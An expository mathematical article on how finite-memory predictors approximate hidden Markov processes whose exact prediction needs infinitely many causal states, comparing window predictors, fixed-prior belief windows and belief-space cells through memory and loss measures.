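# Finite-memory approximations of processes with infinite statistical complexity

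## Why perfect prediction can need infinitely many states, and how to measure what is lost without them

A finite-memory approximation of a random process is a predictor that sorts every possible past into one of finitely many classes and forecasts the future from the class alone. For some processes, such a predictor can be exact. A biased coin needs one class, and a Markov chain, whose next symbol depends only on the current one, needs one class per symbol. Other processes need infinitely many classes for exact prediction, including some generated by mechanisms with only two or three internal states.

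In the 1950s, while studying functions of Markov chains, David Blackwell found that perfect prediction can need infinitely many states. Since 1989 James Crutchfield and his co-workers have developed computational mechanics, a theory that measures how much of the past an optimal predictor has to store. This amount, the statistical complexity, is infinite for the processes treated here, so every predictor with finite memory loses some predictive accuracy. Measuring that loss requires a precise account of what the perfect predictor stores, and a choice of units for memory and for loss.

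### A hidden regime and a noisy signal

Here, a process is a stationary random sequence of symbols Y₁, Y₂, … from a finite alphabet. Stationary means that the probability of any word w, P(Y₁…Y_L = w), does not depend on where in the sequence the word starts.

A hidden Markov model is a finite mechanism that generates a process. It moves between hidden states with probabilities P(H_{t+1} = j | H_t = i), and in state i it emits the symbol y with probability g_i(y). An observer sees only the symbols.

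The running example, the two-regime model, comes from Feng and Meng (2026), *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*. An alarm depends on a hidden operating regime, which is 0 or 1 and flips with probability 1/5 at each step. The alarm symbol is also 0 or 1, and it differs from the current regime with probability 1/10.

Everything that past symbols reveal about the regime fits into the belief: the probability distribution over hidden states given the symbols seen so far. (Much of the literature says "mixed state".) With two regimes a single number u carries it,

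u = P(H_{t+1} = 1 | Y₁…Y_t),

the probability that regime 1 will hold when the next symbol arrives. Each new symbol changes u in two steps. Bayes' rule reweights the regimes by how likely each was to emit the symbol, and then the possible flip pulls the result back towards one half. Together the steps give one update map per symbol:

F₁(u) = 1/5 + (3/5) · 9u / (1 + 8u)

F₀(u) = 1/5 + (3/5) · u / (9 − 8u)

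Before any symbol arrives, u = 1/2. If the first symbol is a 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability of regime 1 to 0.9, and the possible flip lowers it to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. If a second 1 follows, Bayes' rule gives 0.666/0.692 ≈ 0.962, and the flip lowers this to about 0.777. If the sequence is 01, the belief falls to 0.26 after the 0 and rises to about 0.656 after the 1. The pasts 11 and 01 end in the same symbol but lead to different forecasts.

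The same method works for any hidden Markov model. With N hidden states, the belief is a list of N probabilities that sum to one, so N − 1 numbers describe it. The update multiplies each probability by the chance that its state emits the observed symbol, rescales the list to sum to one, and applies the transition matrix.

### Why no two pasts can share a state

Perfect prediction does not require the whole past. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, put two pasts into the same causal state exactly when they give the same distribution over futures:

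x ~ x′ if and only if P(future | x) = P(future | x′).

Any other sorting of pasts that predicts equally well is, up to events of probability zero, a finer version of this one. So the causal states are the least a perfect predictor can distinguish. The statistical complexity is their entropy in bits,

Cμ = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), summed over causal states s.

Causal states form a unifilar model, meaning that the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Hidden states often lack this property. The two-regime model is not unifilar, because when regime 1 emits a 1, the next regime can be either one. The beliefs about its regime do form a unifilar model, since F₀ and F₁ determine the next belief from the current one, but this model has more states.

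Different beliefs correspond to different causal states only if they predict different futures. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, describe a two-state model whose beliefs form an uncountable fractal set, although every belief assigns the next symbol the same probabilities. The process is a fair coin, so it has only one causal state. They call such cases rare and easy to check for. In the two-regime model, the next symbol is 1 with probability 1/10 + 4u/5, which differs whenever u differs, so beliefs and causal states match one to one.

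Because of the flip, every belief after the first update lies between 0.2 and 0.8. To count the beliefs, Feng and Meng work out where the two maps send this interval. F₁ sends it to [8/13, 29/37], roughly 0.615 to 0.784, and F₀ sends it to [8/37, 5/13], roughly 0.216 to 0.385. A gap of 3/13, or about 0.23, separates the two images, so anyone who knows the current belief can read off the latest symbol.

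The same argument applies to earlier symbols. Both maps are strictly increasing, so they send disjoint intervals to disjoint intervals. The four words of length two therefore lead to four separate intervals of belief, and the words of length L lead to 2^L of them. Both maps are also contractions. Each further symbol of known past shrinks the interval to at most 135/169, about 80%, of its length, so an infinite past determines the belief exactly. Two infinite pasts that differ anywhere lead to different beliefs. Since there are uncountably many infinite binary sequences, this model has uncountably many causal states, each containing exactly one past, and no two pasts can be merged without loss.

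The statistical complexity is then infinite as well. Feng and Meng show that no word of length L has probability above 0.74^L, so the last L symbols have an entropy of at least 0.43 L bits. The causal state determines these symbols for every L, so its entropy is at least as large.

However, the older a symbol is, the less it affects the belief. When only one symbol has been seen, changing it from 1 to 0 moves the belief by 0.48. Changing the first symbol of 11 moves it by about 0.12, and changing the first symbol of 111 moves it by about 0.015. The perfect predictor keeps infinitely many distinctions, but almost all of them are tiny.

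### Finite, countable and uncountable sets of causal states

A process can have infinitely many causal states and still have finite statistical complexity. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (Venegas-Li and Crutchfield, 2023) gives two examples with infinitely many causal states, one with finite statistical complexity and one with infinite. The sources emit quantum bits, but the measured outcomes are ordinary binary sequences generated by hidden Markov models, and their quantum origin does not affect how the causal states are counted.

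One source generates random binary sequences that never contain two 0s in a row. Two causal states suffice, because prediction depends only on whether the last symbol was a 0. The statistical complexity is 0.918 bits.

Another source has two hidden states and one ambiguous transition. When the observer sees a 1, they know which hidden state the source is in, and each 0 after that makes them less certain. Their belief about the hidden state depends only on the number of 0s since the last 1, so there is one causal state for each count 0, 1, 2, … and the set of causal states is countably infinite. The statistical complexity is still only 3.69 bits, because long runs of 0s are exponentially rare and contribute almost nothing to the entropy. The Simple Nonunifilar Source, a standard test case, also has a countably infinite set of causal states.

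The two-regime model falls into the uncountable class, where the complexity diverges. Blackwell's 1957 work suggested that this is the normal case for models that are not unifilar, but Venegas-Li and Crutchfield still list it as a conjecture. They report no violation among the measured quantum sources they have examined, which supports the conjecture but does not prove it.

### Infinite memory, very little to predict

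Two further quantities describe the process itself, whatever predictor one uses. The entropy rate h is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when the whole past is known:

h = lim H(Y₁…Y_L) / L as L → ∞, in bits per symbol.

For a unifilar model Claude Shannon's formula gives h as an average over the model's states of the uncertainty about the next symbol. Applied to the hidden states of a model that is not unifilar, the formula goes wrong. In the two-regime model it would return 0.469 bits, the uncertainty left to someone who could see the regime. Blackwell's correction, which *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) restates in modern notation, averages over beliefs instead:

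h = −∫ dμ(u) Σ_y P(y | u) log₂ P(y | u),

where μ is the long-run distribution of the belief. Venegas-Li and Crutchfield evaluate the integral by following the belief along one long sequence and averaging as they go. For the two-regime model h comes to about 0.883 bits, against 1 bit for a fair coin.

The excess entropy E is the information that the whole past carries about the whole future:

E = I[past ; future] = lim (H(Y₁…Y_L) − hL) as L → ∞.

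A hidden Markov model with N hidden states has E of at most log₂ N, because the past gives information about the future only through the current hidden state, which carries at most log₂ N bits. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) call this bound trivial in *Prediction with a Short Memory*. In the two-regime model, the bound is 1 bit. Because the regime can flip, one hidden state carries at most 0.28 bits about the next, and observation errors reduce E further. Computing the entropies of short blocks gives E of about 0.125 bits.

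So a predictor of the two-regime model needs infinitely many states to capture an eighth of a bit. Shalizi and Moore note that Cμ is never smaller than E. In the two-regime model, the gap between them is infinite. Sharan and colleagues warn against reading E as a memory requirement. They cite a result of Harsha and co-authors that for some pairs of past and future, the shortest summary that preserves all predictive information is exponentially longer than that information, even on average.

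Approximation works because the belief is a single number between 0.2 and 0.8, nearby values give nearly the same forecasts, and there is little predictable information to lose. With N hidden states, the belief has N − 1 coordinates and the predictable information E stays below log₂ N.

### Three ways to count memory

When perfect prediction is not achievable, a predictor uses a predictive feature R, which is a finite summary of the past. For example, R could be the last five symbols or the belief rounded to two decimals. R does not have to be updatable from its previous value and the new symbol alone, and requiring this can considerably increase the memory needed.

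The simplest measure of memory is log₂ K, where K is the number of values R can take. It is the right measure for a device with a fixed register, because the register must have room for every value, however rare.

The entropy of the feature, H[R] = −Σ P(r) log₂ P(r), gives little weight to rare values. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) calls it the coding cost. It is roughly the average number of bits needed to store R when frequent values get short codes. For the countable source above, log₂ K is infinite, but the entropy of the causal states is 3.69 bits.

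The information that R keeps about the past, I[past ; R], is the smallest of the three. It equals H[R] whenever the past determines R, and it drops below H[R] when the summary contains randomness of its own. Take the last symbol of the two-regime model as the feature. All three measures equal 1 bit. Now let the predictor store that symbol incorrectly one time in ten, at random. The feature still has two equally likely values, but it keeps only 0.53 bits about the past. In general

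I[past ; R] ≤ H[R] ≤ log₂ K.

Interpreting a bound on memory therefore requires knowing which measure it concerns. A lower bound on I[past ; R] is a lower bound on all three measures, but an upper bound on it does not limit how many states a real device needs.

### Three ways to count loss

Marzen and Crutchfield measure loss by the predictive distortion, the information about the whole future that goes missing when R replaces the past:

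d(R) = I[past ; future | R] = E − I[R ; future].

The distortion d is 0 when R predicts perfectly and E when R is useless. R cannot contain more information about the future than about the past, so E − d is at most I[past ; R], the memory R uses. Distortion is suited to measuring how much a summary at one moment helps predict the whole future. It does not depend on the method used to turn R into a forecast.

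The excess log loss per symbol is the more practical measure. A predictor's log loss on a symbol is −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability it gave to that symbol. The perfect predictor's log loss averages h, and a predictor's excess is its average log loss minus h. This equals the average relative entropy between the true next-symbol distribution and the predictor's own. Feng and Meng split the excess into the information about the next symbol that R has dropped and the error of the rule that converts R into probabilities. Only better memory reduces the first part. Language modellers already use this scale, since perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss.

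Averages, however, can hide failures after unusual pasts. Sharan and colleagues find average error meaningful for tasks such as financial forecasting, but they doubt it where long-range dependencies matter, since a predictor can score well while ignoring them. The strictest measure used here is the worst-case log-ratio error. Feng and Meng require that for every possible past and every future event B, the predictor's answer G(B) satisfies

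e^(−ε) ≤ G(B) / P(B | past) ≤ e^ε.

The tolerance ε is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). At ε = 0.1, every predicted probability is within about 10% of the true probability, even for one-in-a-million events. This measure suits someone who needs to know, for example, how likely an alarm is in the next hundred steps, and who cannot accept a bad answer even after a rare history. A predictor that meets this tolerance also has an excess log loss of at most ε nats per symbol, but a small average loss does not guarantee accuracy for every event.

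The three losses differ even for the crudest predictor of the two-regime model, which ignores the past and keeps its belief at 1/2. Its distortion is the full E, about 0.125 bits. Its excess log loss is 1 − 0.883, about 0.117 bits per symbol. Its worst-case error is at least 0.75 nats, because after a long run of 0s it assigns more than twice the correct probability to a long run of 1s.

The first two numbers are close but measure different losses. The distortion, 0.125 bits, is the total loss over an unlimited future when the observer discards the past once and then sees and uses every later symbol. The predictor that never updates its belief discards the past again at every step and loses 0.117 bits each time.

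## Remembering only the last L symbols

The simplest way to improve on a predictor that ignores the past is to remember only the last L symbols. Each string of L symbols, called a window, is one memory state. When a new symbol arrives, the predictor appends it and drops the oldest. Its forecast is the true probability of the next symbol given the window. Statisticians call this predictor an order-L Markov model, and language modellers call it an n-gram model with n = L + 1.

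With an alphabet of a symbols there are at most a^L windows, so the predictor needs a register of at most L log₂ a bits. Its average log loss is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains once the window is known:

h(L) = H(Y_{L+1} | Y₁…Y_L).

With no memory of earlier symbols, the uncertainty of the next symbol is h(0). Extra information never raises average uncertainty, so h(L) never increases with L, and it tends to the entropy rate h. The excess log loss of the window predictor is therefore h(L) − h.

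### A bound that holds for every process

The excess entropy E limits how large this loss can be. By the chain rule, the entropy of a block of L symbols is h(0) + h(1) + … + h(L−1). Subtracting hL and letting L grow turns the definition of E into a sum over window lengths:

E = Σ [h(ℓ) − h], summed over ℓ = 0, 1, 2, …

No term is negative, and no term is larger than the one before it. The first L + 1 terms are therefore all at least as large as the last of them, h(L) − h. Together they cannot exceed E, which gives

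h(L) − h ≤ E / (L + 1).

In the two-regime model, the belief after a single 1 is 0.74, so the next symbol is another 1 with probability 0.692, which leaves 0.891 bits of uncertainty. If the last two symbols agree, which happens 69.2% of the time, the next symbol repeats them with probability 0.722 and the uncertainty is 0.853 bits. If they differ, the next symbol matches the latest one with probability 0.625 and the uncertainty is 0.955 bits. The average uncertainty with two symbols is 0.884 bits.

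| Window length L | Windows | Next-symbol uncertainty h(L), bits | Excess log loss, bits | Bound E/(L+1), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0000 | 0.1165 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8909 | 0.0074 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8841 | 0.0007 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8835 | 0.00005 | 0.031 |

Remembering one symbol removes 94% of the excess loss, even though the perfect predictor for this process has uncountably many states. The bound is correct for every L, but for L > 0 it is far too pessimistic here.

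Sharan and colleagues prove almost the same bound, E/L, for any distribution over sequences, stationary or not. They divide the sequence into blocks of length L and apply the chain rule inside each block. Their intuition is that whenever the window predictor does badly, the symbol it predicted poorly must carry information about the older past. That symbol then enters the window and improves later forecasts. Since the past contains only E bits of information about the future, bad forecasts cannot continue for long.

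For a hidden Markov model with n hidden states, E is at most log n, so a window of (log n)/ε symbols is enough for an average excess of ε. This window length does not depend on the mixing time, which is how long the model takes to forget its starting state. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a model that steps through n hidden states in a fixed cycle, repeating one binary string of length n. The model never forgets its starting state, but a window of order log n symbols is enough to predict it well, because a short stretch of the string usually identifies the position in the cycle.

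For the two-regime model with a target of 0.01 bits, the hidden-state version of the bound gives a window of 100 symbols and the sharper version, with E = 0.125, gives 12, but one symbol is enough. For other models the bound is close to the window actually needed. Sharan and colleagues show that for every ε below 1/4 there are hidden Markov models for which a window of c(log n)/ε symbols, with c a fixed constant, cannot bring the average error below ε. So no general argument can improve on the 1/L rate, and any faster rate must depend on properties of the particular process.

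### The price of learning a window predictor

The predictor so far has used the true probabilities. Sharan and colleagues also consider one that estimates them by counting which symbol followed each window in a single long sequence. For a hidden Markov model this naive method works if the sequence has at least a^(cL) symbols for some constant c, with L of order (log n)/ε. They measure its error as the summed absolute difference between the predicted and true next-symbol probabilities. Log loss is unsuitable here because a symbol that has never followed a given window gets an estimated probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite if that symbol then occurs.

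A hidden Markov model has only about n² + na parameters, and with unlimited computing time, a number of symbols of that order is enough to learn a good predictor. The obstacle to using so little data is computational. Sharan and colleagues assume that a certain class of constraint satisfaction problems is hard to refute strongly, which roughly means that no fast algorithm can certify that every assignment of the variables breaks a substantial share of the constraints. Under that assumption, for some hidden Markov models, any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the alphabet size needs a^Ω((log n)/ε) symbols. This matches the naive counting method up to the constant in the exponent. For small alphabets, they prove a similar but slightly weaker result by assuming that parities are hard to learn from noisy examples.

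These lower bounds are conditional, and they concern the worst models in a family. The hard models contain a hidden parity (whether a sum of bits is even or odd), which a little noise in the symbols destroys. Sharan and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that a process might need much less data if a window predictor can still forecast it after its symbols are randomly corrupted.

### How the loss falls and the number of windows grows

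For a process generated by a finite hidden Markov model, the loss of a window predictor generally falls much faster than 1/L once L is large. Marzen and Crutchfield start from the known result that h(L) − h shrinks like e^(−λL) for some rate λ that depends on the process. The predictive distortion of a window is the tail of the sum for E:

d(L) = [h(L) − h] + [h(L+1) − h] + …

The tail of a geometric series shrinks at the same rate as its terms, so d(L) also falls like e^(−λL).

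The number of length-L windows with positive probability grows as about e^(h₀L), where h₀ is the topological entropy. If every binary string can occur, h₀ is ln 2. The entropy of the window grows as hL, more slowly than h₀L, because most of the probability is on a small fraction of the possible strings. Here h₀, h and λ are all in nats per symbol.

To reach a distortion d, the window needs about L = (1/λ) ln(1/d) symbols. Putting this length into the two growth laws gives Marzen and Crutchfield's trade-off:

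K ∼ (1/d)^(h₀/λ) windows,

H[R] ∼ (h/λ) log(1/d).

The number of states grows as a power of 1/d, whereas the coding cost grows logarithmically in 1/d. In the two-regime model every binary string can occur, and each extra symbol cuts the distortion by a factor of about twelve, so λ is roughly 2.5 and the exponent h₀/λ is about 0.28. Cutting the distortion tenfold takes about one more symbol, which doubles the number of windows.

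The rate λ comes from the matrix W of transition probabilities between beliefs. The largest eigenvalue of W is 1, and the spectral gap γ is 1 minus the size of the next largest. Marzen and Crutchfield use the result that the distortion shrinks like (1 − γ)^L, so λ = ln(1/(1 − γ)). If γ is nearly zero, so is λ, and the exponent h₀/λ becomes very large. This can happen even when the process has only two causal states.

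### A two-state process that defeats short windows

The Even Process has two states, A and B. In state A it emits a 0 and stays in A, or emits a 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B it always emits a 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in runs of even length. The model is unifilar, and A and B are its causal states, so a predictor with two memory states is perfect. The statistical complexity and the excess entropy are both about 0.918 bits.

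A window predictor can also determine the state exactly if its window contains a 0, by counting the 1s since then. A window made up entirely of 1s does not show whether the run so far is even or odd. For even L, such a window has probability 2^(−L/2), and the predictor then misses all 0.918 bits. The distortion is therefore 0.918 × 2^(−L/2), which halves with every two additional symbols. The factor per symbol is 1/√2, about 0.71, which matches the spectral gap of about 0.3 that *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2018) reports for this process.

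They consider algorithms that cluster pasts of length M by the futures of length N that follow them. Such an algorithm loses information by truncating both the past and the future, and the total lost is at most d(M) + d(N). It must also store a probability for every pair of past and future. They estimate that the practical limit is a matrix of about 100,000 by 100,000 entries, which restricts M and N to about 16 for binary sequences. They find that most published analyses use lengths below 5.

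For the Even Process, Marzen and Crutchfield find that capturing 90% of E takes pasts and futures of about 8 symbols each. They calculate that an earlier analysis, which used pasts of 3 and futures of 2, captured only 27%. Calculating directly from the block entropies gives 88% for lengths 8 and 8, 91% for 9 and 9, and 32% for 3 and 2. By either calculation, the earlier analysis missed most of the predictable information in a process that two states predict perfectly.

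If state A emits a 1 with probability 0.99 instead of 1/2, long runs of 1s become common and the distortion falls much more slowly as L grows. In this case λ = ½ ln(1/0.99), about 0.005, so halving the distortion takes about 138 more symbols. These multiply the number of possible windows by about 7 × 10²⁸, but raise the entropy of the window by only about 5.6 bits, because nearly all of those windows are extremely rare. As the probability approaches 1, λ approaches 0, although two causal states still suffice.

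Statistical complexity is therefore a poor guide to how long a window has to be. It is infinite in the two-regime model, yet one symbol of memory captures 93% of E. In the Even Process it is below one bit, but a window needs seven symbols to capture 90% of E, even when the calculation includes the whole future. The length needed depends on how quickly the symbols in the window make older ones irrelevant.

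Merging windows that lead to the same forecasts leaves only three classes in the Even Process: state A, state B, and "all 1s so far". This does not reduce the distortion, because the all-1s window is as uninformative as before. For most processes with infinitely many causal states, merging also does little to reduce the number of classes. Marzen and Crutchfield remark that applying the causal-state relation to windows often merges nothing. In the two-regime model it merges nothing, because every window gives a different belief.

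Windows do even worse under the worst-case log-ratio error. After an odd run of 1s, the Even Process is in state B and cannot emit a 0. A predictor whose window contains only 1s must give 0 a positive probability, because the run might have been even. The ratio of predicted to true probability is then infinite, so no window length meets any finite tolerance ε, however small the average loss.

### Starting from a fixed prior

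An observer can also use the last L symbols to approximate the belief, by assuming a fixed prior over hidden states L steps ago and updating it with those symbols. In the two-regime model with a prior of 1/2, the window 11 gives the belief 0.777, which was used to compute the 0.722 above. If the prior is the long-run distribution of the hidden state, the forecasts are exactly those of the order-L Markov model. Any other prior does no better on average log loss, but the choice matters little if the prior's effect fades quickly as the belief is updated, a property control theorists call filter stability.

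The two-regime model has it, though the speed of forgetting depends on the symbols. During a long run of identical symbols, each symbol shrinks a small difference between two beliefs to about 10% of its size. When the symbols strictly alternate, the difference shrinks only to about 43%. Because no symbol leaves more than about 80% of it, a belief that started from 1/2, at most 0.3 away from the true one, is off by at most 0.3 × 0.8^L after L symbols, whatever the symbols were. (The Hilbert metric, which the section on rounded beliefs uses, gives contraction bounds of this kind for models with more hidden states.)

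Most work on fixed-prior windows comes from control, where they are used in partially observed Markov decision processes. A controller receives noisy observations of a hidden state and chooses actions that affect how the state changes. It tries to minimise a total cost in which a cost t steps ahead is weighted by β^t, for some discount factor β below 1. The best action depends on the belief, which in general takes uncountably many values. A finite-memory controller keeps only the last N observations and actions.

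In *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, Kara and Yüksel (2020) replace the true belief with the one obtained by updating a fixed prior on the window. This leaves finitely many beliefs, so they can compute the best policy for the approximate problem. They then bound the extra cost of using that policy in the real system by the average distance between the true and approximate beliefs. Yu and Bertsekas (2008) had already shown that, under certain conditions, some finite window comes within any desired margin of the best average cost, but they did not establish how long the window has to be.

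For an explicit rate, Kara and Yüksel rely on a theorem of McDonald and Yüksel. It uses the Dobrushin coefficient δ, which measures how much the rows of a probability table overlap. For each pair of rows one adds up the smaller of the two entries in every column, and δ is the lowest such sum. Identical rows give 1 and rows with no overlap give 0. Let δ(T) be the coefficient of the transition table, taken at the worst action, and δ(Q) the coefficient of the observation table. Define

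α = (1 − δ(T)) (2 − δ(Q)).

After n steps, the average total variation distance between the belief that starts from the true prior and the one that starts from the fixed prior is at most 2αⁿ, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2. The bound also requires the fixed prior to give positive probability to every state that has positive probability under the true prior, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

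If α is below 1, the error falls exponentially with the length of the window. If α is 1 or more, the theorem gives no useful bound. This happens in the two-regime model, where δ(T) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and δ(Q) = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so α = 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. The model still forgets its prior at least as fast as 0.8^L, so the condition α < 1 is sufficient for exponential forgetting but not necessary. The bound assumes that mixing of the hidden state brings the two beliefs closer together, but that an observation may drive them apart by a factor of up to 2 − δ(Q).

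Oddly, the test fails with a perfect sensor, where δ(Q) is 0 and α rises to 1.2, even though a single observation would make the two beliefs identical. A sensor that is wrong one time in five gives α = 0.96 and passes. If the hidden state changes deterministically, δ(T) is 0 and α is at least 1 for any sensor, so the test can never succeed. Kara and Yüksel point out that weaker stability conditions still guarantee that long windows work, but without the explicit rate.

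Kim (2026), in *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, assumes that, under the policies considered, the average Wasserstein distance between beliefs from different priors shrinks at least as fast as ρ^t for some ρ below 1. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one belief into the other, so it suits continuous states such as positions. The error of the fixed-prior belief with window length H is then at most a constant times ρ^H. For a fixed policy, using the approximate belief instead of the true one to calculate the cost changes the total by at most a constant times that error, divided by 1 − β.

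Kim then extends the bound to the gap between the best controller with full memory and the best with finite memory, but the proof does not support this step because it reverses an inequality. It uses the fact that the finite-memory policy minimises the approximate cost, but subtracting a smaller number leaves a larger difference. The result for a fixed policy does not depend on this step.

The experiment tests the fixed-policy result by simulating an object that moves along a line, with windows from 0 to 100 steps. The controller observes the object's position with noise and never observes its velocity. The belief error fell roughly exponentially with the window length, and the change in calculated cost was roughly proportional to that error. The controller always acted on the full belief, so the experiment does not measure the cost that a controller with a short memory would incur. Kim also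 proves that for some systems the window must include past actions, because observations alone cannot determine the belief if they do not show how the controller has changed the state.

Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, asks what happens when the controller has to learn from experience. The analysis starts from an exact description of the situation: the belief N steps ago together with all observations and actions since. Replacing the old belief by a fixed prior leaves only the window. Let L_t be the average total variation distance, N steps after time t, between the beliefs that start from the true belief and from the fixed prior, under the worst policy for those N steps. If no single step costs more than c, the optimal cost of the approximate problem differs on average from the true optimum by at most

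c/(1 − β) · Σ β^t L_t, summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Kara notes that L_t falls exponentially with N only in some cases, and refers to filter stability results for them.

Learning requires further conditions. A standard method for estimating the cost of a given policy converges if the windows and costs settle into stable long-run frequencies. It is enough that every action has at least some fixed positive probability after every window, and that the hidden state's transition probabilities also have a positive minimum. A policy can meet the condition on actions by occasionally choosing an action at random. Q-learning, which tries to learn the best policy directly, may not converge when it describes windows by arbitrary features, but it does converge under similar conditions when it keeps a separate table entry for each window or group of windows.

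The bounds require long windows when the discount factor β is close to 1. Suppose that the regime flips with probability 1/4 instead of 1/5, so that α = 0.9, and that a controller has two actions, neither of which affects the regime, and incurs a cost of at most 1 per step, with β = 0.99. The theorem of McDonald and Yüksel gives L_t ≤ 2 × 0.9^N, and Kara's bound becomes 20,000 × 0.9^N. To guarantee an error below 1, when the total cost can be as high as 100, N has to be at least 94. That makes about 8 × 10⁵⁶ possible windows of observations and actions. Almost all of them lead to a belief that matches another window's to many decimal places, but a table indexed by windows has a separate entry for each.

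## Dividing the space of beliefs into finitely many cells

A predictor can avoid using separate states for nearly identical beliefs by grouping pasts by the beliefs they lead to. Marzen and Crutchfield divide the space of beliefs into small cubes, and the predictor remembers only which cube contains the current belief. It forecasts using the average belief over all pasts whose beliefs lie in that cube.

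The possible beliefs form a simplex, which is a line segment for two hidden states and a triangle for three. A grid of cubic cells of side w covers it, and only cells that contain a reachable belief count as memory states. In the two-regime model, 4 cells are occupied when w = 0.1. When w = 0.01, there are 60 cells between 0.2 and 0.8, but only 18 are occupied because the reachable beliefs have many gaps between them.

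The current cell helps predict future symbols, but the cells alone do not define a working finite-state machine. The old cell and the new symbol do not always determine the new cell, so finding it generally requires the exact belief.

### Counting cells and measuring their entropy

As the cell width w shrinks, the number of occupied cells grows as K ∼ (1/w)^dim₀, where dim₀ is the box-counting dimension. The entropy of the cell containing the current belief, computed from the cells' long-run probabilities, grows as H[R] ∼ dim₁ log(1/w), where dim₁ is the information dimension.

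A finite set of beliefs has dimension 0 in both senses, and beliefs spread evenly along a line segment have dimension 1. Fractal sets lie in between. Because entropy never exceeds log K, dim₁ is never larger than dim₀. Neither can exceed N − 1, the dimension of the simplex.

For two hidden states, Jurgens and Crutchfield give a simple formula for dim₁. Let c be the average rate at which the update maps contract, that is, minus the long-run average of the logarithm of their slope. After k symbols there are about e^(hk) typical words, with h in nats, and each leads to an interval of beliefs that has shrunk by a factor of about e^(−ck). If the two maps send beliefs to separate ranges, these intervals do not overlap, and

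dim₁ = h / c.

In the two-regime model, c follows from h. If the predictor gave probability p to the symbol that arrived, the corresponding map has slope 0.054/p². The average logarithm of the slope is therefore ln 0.054 + 2h. With h = 0.612 nats this is −1.69, so c = 1.69 and dim₁ is about 0.36.

The words of length L lead to 2^L separate intervals, and the box-counting dimension dim₀ is the power s for which the sum of the interval lengths, each raised to the power s, neither grows nor shrinks as L increases. For the two-regime model, dim₀ is about 0.54. The two dimensions differ because runs of repeated symbols are common and lead to very short intervals, so the probability is concentrated on a small part of the set.

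### From nearby beliefs to nearby futures

To find the loss, Marzen and Crutchfield compare two beliefs in the same cube. Each coordinate differs by at most w, so the absolute differences add up to at most Nw. (They write √N·w. This is the length of the cube's diagonal, which bounds the Euclidean distance and not the sum, but the difference only affects a constant.)

The distribution of the next L symbols is a mixture of N distributions, one for each hidden state, weighted by the belief. The summed absolute difference between the mixtures for two beliefs is at most the summed absolute difference between the beliefs. Nearby beliefs therefore give similar distributions over the next L symbols, however large L is.

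A standard inequality turns this closeness into a difference in entropy. With it, Marzen and Crutchfield bound d_L, the information about the next L symbols that the cell loses, by

H_b(√N·w/2) + (w L log₂ a)/2 bits,

where a is the size of the alphabet and H_b(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. For a fixed L, this shrinks roughly in proportion to w, apart from a logarithmic factor.

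If the distortion d for the whole future also scales like w, then K ∼ (1/d)^dim₀ cells with an entropy of dim₁ log(1/d) are enough. The scaling laws for windows give a second way to reach the same distortion. Taking the cheaper of the two, Marzen and Crutchfield arrive at

K ≲ (1/d)^min(h₀/λ, dim₀),

H[R] ≲ min(h/λ, dim₁) · log(1/d),

where h₀ is the topological entropy and λ is the rate at which a window predictor's loss decays. Both are upper bounds, since some cleverer way of sorting pasts might need less memory.

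### Extending the bound to an unlimited future

For any fixed cell width w, the second term of the bound on d_L grows without limit as the forecast length L increases, whereas d concerns the whole future. Marzen and Crutchfield would like to let w shrink first and then let L grow. They can exchange the two limits if the bound approaches zero at a rate that does not depend on L.

They give what they call a plausibility argument for this, in which they assume that the first term of the bound dominates once w is small enough. But that term dominates only while L is small compared with log(1/w), so how small w has to be depends on L. The argument therefore does not justify the exchange.

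A short argument that their paper does not contain closes the gap. The past affects the future only through the current hidden state, so a cell cannot lose more information about the future than it loses about that state:

d ≤ I[belief ; hidden state | cell].

The right-hand side does not involve L. It equals the average relative entropy between a belief u and the mean belief ū of its cell. Relative entropy is at most the chi-squared distance, the sum of (u_i − ū_i)²/ū_i over hidden states i. Averaging over the cell turns each term into the variance of u_i divided by its mean. If a non-negative quantity varies within an interval of width w, its variance is at most w times its mean. Every term is therefore at most w, and

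d ≤ N w nats.

So Marzen and Crutchfield's conclusion is correct for every finite hidden Markov model, and it holds without the logarithmic factor. For the two-regime model with w = 0.01, the distortion is at most 0.02 nats, or 0.029 bits, out of the 0.125 bits of information that the past contains about the future.

### Why the loss usually shrinks with the square of the cell width

For many models the guarantee can be much better. The argument below is an original deduction that neither Marzen and Crutchfield nor Feng and Meng state. However, Feng and Meng use both of its main steps, one to bound the error of answers about future events and the other to bound the total loss of a machine that generates long forecasts.

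Suppose every reachable belief gives each hidden state a probability of at least m, where m is positive. This is true whenever all transition probabilities are positive, and we can take m to be the smallest of them. In the two-regime model, m is 0.2.

Let u be the true belief and z the mean belief of its cell. A future event B has probability v_i if the hidden state is i, so its true probability is P(B) = Σ u_i v_i and the predicted one is Q(B) = Σ z_i v_i. The ratio of these two weighted sums must lie between the smallest and the largest of the ratios u_i/z_i. Since u_i and z_i differ by at most w and z_i is at least m,

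1 − w/m ≤ P(B)/Q(B) ≤ 1 + w/m.

This holds for every event, however far in the future and however unlikely. The relative entropy between the true and predicted distributions over futures is at most their chi-squared distance, the average under Q of (P/Q − 1)². No value of P/Q − 1 is larger than w/m in size, so

d ≤ (w/m)² nats.

The loss is quadratic because a forecast that assigns slightly too much probability to some futures must assign slightly too little to others, and these errors cancel to first order in the average log loss.

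Solving for the cell width gives w = m√d, which halves both exponents:

K ≲ (1/d)^(dim₀/2),

H[R] ≲ (dim₁/2) · log(1/d).

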